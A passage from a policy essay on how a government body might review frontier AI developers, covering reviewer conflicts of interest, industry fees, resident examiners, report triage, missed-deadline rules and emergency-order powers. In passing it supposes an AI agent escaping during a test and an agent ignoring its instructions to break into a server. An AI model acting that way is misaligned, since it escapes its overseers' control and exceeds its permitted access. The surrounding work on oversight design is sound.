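The people best able to judge a developer's tests have often worked for a developer themselves. Khan notes that the government lacks the laboratories' methods, talent and access to models. If it excluded everyone with laboratory experience, as the White House did when it removed Burns, it would lose many of the strongest candidates. But a reviewer who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work there soon, might judge its tests too leniently.

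Federal law already covers reviewers who own shares in AI companies. It is a crime for an official to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Officials usually resolve the conflict by selling the investment, and those required to sell can often defer the tax. Officials hired from a private company may be unable to sell their shares until it arranges a sale or goes public, and until then they must stay out of matters that affect it. Ethics rules also normally bar new officials from matters involving a former employer for a year.

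These rules work well in a large agency but badly in a team of eight. If both biologists had come from Anthropic, nobody would be left to review Anthropic's biology results. The body should recruit its two specialists in each field from different employers, and keep an outside expert available for cases neither can take.

The rules on leaving government are weaker. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, but most can take a job at that company immediately and advise it privately. A stricter rule in bank supervision makes senior examiners wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they recently examined. A frontier AI law should copy this rule, and fund the examiner's pay for part of that year if the wait deters applicants.

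A longer ban could do more harm than good. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for firms that defend companies against it had generally been tougher while in government, perhaps because winning hard cases showed future employers their skill. It also found some signs of the opposite in the commission's Washington office. AI reviewers may also differ from lawyers, since a laboratory wants researchers who can build models and gains little from hiring someone good at finding fault with its reports.

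### Taxes or industry fees

Funding a reviewing body from general taxation keeps it financially independent of the companies it reviews but makes it depend on Congress. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tested became far more capable. A fee on developers can grow with the work. Divided equally among six developers, IFP's $84 million would cost each of them $14 million a year. The company in the earlier example, with $60 billion in annual revenue, earns that in about two hours.

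A body funded by developers' fees may start to treat the developers as customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could sometimes choose a different regulator by changing their type of licence. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them. If six developers paid equally, each would provide about 17% of the reviewing body's fee income. Developers could not choose another federal regulator, but they could lobby together for lower fees.

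Congress can reduce that risk by setting each company's fee in law, based on its AI spending, so that the reviewing body never negotiates it. A company's fee should not depend on how quickly or favourably the body reviews its reports. New York's Department of Financial Services already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and the RAISE Act appears to extend that approach to large frontier developers.

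### Drug-review fees since 1992

The FDA's industry fees are the best-studied example. In the 1980s the agency often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Patients' groups, particularly those representing people with AIDS, argued that the delays were killing people, and companies lost sales while their patents ran down. The FDA said it had too few reviewers, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more.

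The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay instead. They paid annual charges and an application fee, which rose from about $100,000 at the start to more than $4 million by the mid-2020s. The FDA used the money to hire about 600 more people in the first five years. Congress allowed the agency to collect the fees only if its ordinary funding stayed above a set level, so that legislators could not replace tax money with industry money.

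In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90% of standard applications within twelve months and 90% of priority ones within six. The standard target later fell to ten months. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

FDA decisions began to bunch up just before the review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and about 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval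 of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that correcting them left no significant effect. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and stood by the main conclusion. A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. These drugs may still have been harder cases from the start, which reviewers argued about until time ran out. The evidence makes rushed decisions a serious concern but doesn't establish how many problems the deadlines caused.

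Faster reviews also helped patients. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life, even if the act caused all of that loss.

Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees it collected from drug companies on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money strengthened only the review of new drugs. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Companies now provide about two-thirds of the money for drug reviews, so the agency could not easily refuse to negotiate.

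A frontier AI fee should copy the guaranteed minimum of public funding and avoid the negotiated targets. It should pay for incident reviews and repeat tests after release as well as reading the first report. Under most current laws and bills, reviewers would face less pressure to hurry than at the FDA, because a developer does not need approval before it releases a model. The pressure would be much stronger under the American AI Security Act, which sets deadlines for government testing before release.

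### Resident examiners

A levy could also pay for government examiners inside each large developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a regulated company, gives each covered developer a standing team of ten to twelve examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. In the scenario, the examiners notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. Each quarter they also make their own estimate of how much of the company's research is automated, and officials compare it with the company's filing. Separate specialists from a national laboratory, hired under special pay rules, test every developer's models.

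That division of work is sensible because resident examiners learn how one company behaves, while the visiting specialists can compare the same biology test across all the companies. It would also reduce the reading, since an examiner who watched a trial wouldn't need three weeks to work out how the company ran it.

Examiners stationed at one company for years may come to share its views. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to challenge them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the inspectors it stations at power plants to about seven years at one site. AI examiners should move sooner, perhaps every three years, and an official outside the team should review any decision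 to drop a finding.

For the roughly five developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, teams of eleven would mean 55 examiners at a cost of about $19 million a year. The developers could easily afford this, but 55 people is more than CAISI's entire estimated staff. If Congress required every team to start at once, the government would have to hire inexperienced recruits or reassign its existing testers. It would be better to start with two companies and add the others as examiners finish their training.

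## Deadlines, triage and the power to act on a report

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident but would set no deadline for the government to read the report. The U.S. House text would require only that the Under Secretary review every incident report and internal-risk summary that a developer submits. Even if a developer reported stolen model weights on time, the government could legally leave the report unread for a month.

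### Which report to read first

Delays grow quickly when reviewers are nearly always busy. Suppose a small team takes two working days on average to review a report, and reports arrive at random. If the work fills 80% of the team's time, a new report waits about eight working days before anyone starts on it. At 95%, it waits about 38. (In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is the review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the team is busy.)

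Suppose that 5% of the reports are urgent and the busier team always takes those first. On the same assumptions, an urgent report waits about two days, and the others wait about 40 days instead of 38. Sorting therefore adds little delay to the other reports, but it only works if somebody can recognise an urgent report when it arrives.

Reviewers should prioritize reports by how much harm a week's delay could cause, because the most alarming report isn't always the most urgent. Stolen weights can spread within hours, so a quick warning to other companies may help. An agent that escaped during a test may be just as alarming, but if the developer has shut it down and secured the logs, the report can wait a few days. A worrying result on a biology evaluation is much more urgent if the developer plans to release the model within days.

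The FRONTIER Act's incident form would not give reviewers enough information to make that judgement. It requires the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not whether intruders still have access or when the developer plans its next release. The Under Secretary could add both items by regulation.

A second reader would also help. If each reader misses one urgent report in five, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. In practice they will tend to misread the same confusing reports, so the improvement will be smaller, but a second reading of a few hundred reports a year would cost little.

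### From the first reading to a decision

In the earlier example, a company found on 1 March that its model had crossed a bioweapons threshold and planned to release it on 1 June. Suppose the finding came from the sixty-person trial, and the AI Incident Reporting Act required a report to the Commerce Department by 8 March. A reviewer reads the report that day and asks for the model version, the laboratory tasks and the safeguards in use. The company answers on 17 March.

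Government testers could rerun a written biology benchmark in a few days. Repeating the trial with 150 people in each group might take three months, past the release date. Officials would then have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to let the release go ahead, ask the company to limit the model to vetted customers until the larger trial finished, or try to delay the release.

Officials might also struggle to get answers to follow-up questions. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary add items to the incident form, but it doesn't expressly empower the Under Secretary to make a developer answer a particular question about a particular report. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could obtain the material behind an outside assessment, or order a new assessment after an incident. A smaller developer could ignore a follow-up question unless a regulation already covered it.

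Other agencies may need the result too. Health officials would want to know which step in making a pathogen became easier with the model's help. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would need technical details of any software flaw a model discovered so that it could help the affected organisations. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports to personnel with "a specific need to know" and doesn't say whether that includes other agencies' staff. A cautious official might refuse to share a report that another agency urgently needed. Congress could prevent this by listing the agencies that may receive reports and letting each receive only the part it can use.

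### The ignition switch that regulators missed

American road-safety officials had far more reports and stronger powers, and still missed a deadly defect for years. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in October 2000, after Firestone tyre failures, mostly on Ford Explorers, killed more than 200 people. Since 2003, the act has required vehicle makers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular "early warning" data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. NHTSA could also demand documents, open investigations and order recalls.

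General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn the key out of its running position while the car was moving. The engine and power steering then cut out, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. The compensation fund it set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

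NHTSA came close to finding the ignition switch defect in 2007. The head of its defect-assessment team proposed investigating why air bags had failed to inflate in the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, citing 29 complaints, 14 field reports and four fatal crashes. In November, a panel decided the data showed no clear pattern. Officials reviewed the issue again in 2010 but still did not open an investigation. Yet the agency had a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked the ignition switch to the air bags' failure in a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers.

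The Transportation Department's inspector general examined these failures in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). Screening was one of the main weaknesses. NHTSA received about 78,000 consumer complaints in 2014, and a single employee read them first and set aside roughly 90%. An employee working seven hours a day for 240 days a year would have little more than a minute for each complaint.

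The early-warning data was also hard to search. Manufacturers sorted it into broad categories, none specific to ignition switches. One company could record a stalled car as an engine problem while another recorded it as an electrical one.

The inspector general also criticised the agency's training. Staff who interpreted its statistical tests said they had no background in statistics, and the agency did not run the tests according to standard practice, so it could not reliably tell a real trend from chance. The agency also did not check whether manufacturers' data was complete and accurate, and the employees who read the trooper's report did not pursue the connection he had made. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations.

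GM deserves much of the blame. According to documents that The New York Times obtained in 2014, the company told NHTSA that it might not have enough reliable information to assess the cause of one fatal crash. A GM engineer had already concluded that the car had probably lost power. If GM had answered honestly, the 2007 panel might well have opened an investigation.

The trooper's report shows that officials already had an important clue. They were looking for a fault in the air bags, but the explanation was in another part of the car. AI reviewers could make the same mistake. If an agent ignored its instructions and broke into a server, a hacking specialist might study the break-in and never ask why the agent ignored its instructions. Specialists in both hacking and model behavior should see such a report. A reviewer who closes a case should also record what would reopen it, such as a second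 incident involving the same model. The 2007 panel, for example, could have decided to reopen its case after a fifth fatal crash.

### What happens when the reviewer is late

NHTSA reviewed cars that were already on the road. If the government must examine an AI model before release, the law also needs to specify what happens when the examination runs late.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

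Khan objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and five arrive at once. Three could go on sale without an evaluation, and they might include the most dangerous one. Developers would also have less reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, since its delays would free them from the requirement. A developer that expected a bad result could choose a busy month to submit its model.

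The reply is that an understaffed agency should not be able to keep a product off the market indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. Congress could effectively ban new models by cutting the agency's budget, and an official who disliked a company could block its model by not reviewing the report. American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but the case might last longer than the model's commercial life. A delay can also harm the public, because the new model might find software flaws before attackers do or have better safeguards than the model it replaces.

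| Rule | If the reviewer misses the deadline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer may release the model | The requirement disappears when staff are busiest |
| American AI Security Act | The developer may release the model after 30 days, or 60 if the government extends the review | The same, with more time |
| Khan's suggested alternative | The government gets a time-limited extension | An agency may extend reviews routinely |
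| Halt until the review is complete | The developer must wait | An agency can block a model by doing nothing |

A missed deadline would matter less under OpenAI's scheme than under the American AI Security Act. Even a damning evaluation delivered on time could not stop a release under OpenAI's scheme, so a delay would deprive the public of only a published warning. Under the Act, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, as MeriTalk explains. If the agency ran late, the public would lose the bill's only legal barrier.

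The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier proposal that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is harsher on developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a ban on deploying a covered model unless its developer complies with a federal evaluation programme. The penalty is at least $1 million a day. But the ban depends on the developer's cooperation, so a company that had handed over its code, data and weights could argue that it was complying even if the evaluators had barely started.

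The best default depends on what the reviewers have found so far. Suppose a month's delay costs society $300 million, and releasing a model with a flaw that the review would have caught causes $10 billion of harm on average. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the delay avoids an expected $100 million of harm and isn't worth it. If a first screening raises the chance to 10%, the delay avoids an expected $1 billion of harm and is worth it. The figures are invented, and a pandemic could cause far more harm, but the example shows why one rule for every model is too crude.

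A law could require a quick screening in the first week of a review. If the screening found nothing worrying, the developer could release the model on schedule even if the full review was unfinished. If it found a serious warning sign, a named official could extend the review by 30 days by giving written reasons, and could renew the extension once. After that, the government would have to issue an order restricting the model or let the release proceed. Any deadline may encourage rushed decisions, as the research on drug approvals suggests, so the agency should publish how many reviews it finishes in the last few days before a deadline.

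### New chemicals before and after 2016

The United States has tried both automatic permission and a compulsory decision in its chemicals law. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had 90 days from a company's notice to review a new chemical, or 180 if it had good cause. If the EPA did not act by the deadline, the company could start production.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data, so EPA reviewers commonly predicted a chemical's effects from its resemblance to known substances. By then the agency had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals and taken some action to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500, or 11%. Many of the others were probably harmless, but the lack of action did not mean that the EPA had found them safe.

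Since June 2016 the EPA has had to rule on every new chemical before production begins. If it concludes that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds a risk, or lacks the information to judge, it must impose restrictions or a ban. When the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision. The standard fee has been $37,000 since 2024, which is poor compensation for a company with an idle factory.

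The new rule took effect immediately and covered notices that the EPA was already reviewing. The number of open cases roughly doubled from its usual level to about 600 by early 2017. The EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, declared the backlog eliminated that August, but delays continued. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that since 2017 the agency had typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days, and blamed poor workforce planning for part of the problem. In May 2025 the EPA counted more than 504 new chemicals whose reviews were overdue, and announced that it would move more than 130 staff to these and to late pesticide reviews.

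Some of that delay came from companies, which can agree to suspend a review while they gather more data. The change of default was also not the only cause of the reviewer shortage. Under the old rule, an overworked EPA could let a chemical through with little scrutiny, and nobody would have counted it as late. After 2016 the same shortage caused a backlog, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to complain to Congress.

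An agency that is required to decide can still decide carelessly. EPA scientists who assessed new chemicals alleged in 2021 that managers had pressed them to play down dangers and clear cases faster. The agency's inspector general found in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of them. Slow reviews can also cause harm by keeping an older, more toxic chemical in use while its replacement is under review.

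Applying the current chemicals rule to every frontier model would be a mistake. A nine-month wait might be tolerable for a solvent that a company will sell for thirty years, but a developer may have replaced a model before a review that long ends. The EPA's experience does support extending the review of models with serious warning signs, because automatic permission would hide the shortage of reviewers in those cases.

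### Who can restrict a model

Most bodies that receive evaluation results or incident reports have no power to stop a model. The American bills in the table are all pending.

| Body | Can it compel more information? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Not under SB 53 | No |
| CAISI | No, it relies on agreements | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market |
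| Under Secretary, FRONTIER Act | Partly, mainly from the largest developers | No, but must advise the Secretary |
| Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act | No separate power | Yes, through emergency orders |
| National Security Agency, American AI Security Act | Yes, before release | Generally, if the government meets its deadline |
| Homeland Security Department, AI Kill Switch Act | It would receive incident reports | Yes, it could order a slowdown or shutdown |

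The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer binding commitments. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve models in advance, so a slow review never blocks a release. The Commission had apparently not ordered any model off the market by December 2026.

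Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would read the reports, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A narrower order could cut off one group of users or require a particular safeguard. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

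The bill awkwardly defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge losses. Read literally, the definition could already cover a model on sale with weak biology safeguards, even if nobody had planned an attack. A developer would answer that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close. If a court agreed, officials who had only a result of nine out of thirty could not use the power.

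Orders would start as provisional, and in the most urgent cases the Secretary could issue them without warning. A developer served with a provisional order on 1 March would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If the developer waited until the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, 45 days after it began, so the Secretary might have only five days to replace it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

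The Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional order was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts were "materially different". An overworked department that missed the April deadline could therefore lose its power to stop a model that it still considered catastrophically dangerous, which is the case where automatic permission is hardest to defend. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary ask a judge for one short extension.

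A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. That is about 6% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion a year, so some companies could afford it. But a court would also have to issue an injunction once the Attorney General showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act would set a higher fine, up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

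The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly mentioned the act's emergency-order section. If Congress passed several of these bills without coordinating them, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was unenforceable. The rule protects companies from conflicting orders, but the final texts would need to refer to one another.

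Anthropic proposed a stronger power eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. As Khan describes it, Anthropic's framework is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Officials could act on a bad result without first showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Aviation also shows the limits of such a veto. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX before approving it, and grounded the plane in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

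Missing a review deadline is less dangerous if officials can still withdraw the model after its release. They can do this only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, so an extension is easier to justify before an open-weight release. The developer could offer the model through its own servers while it waited.
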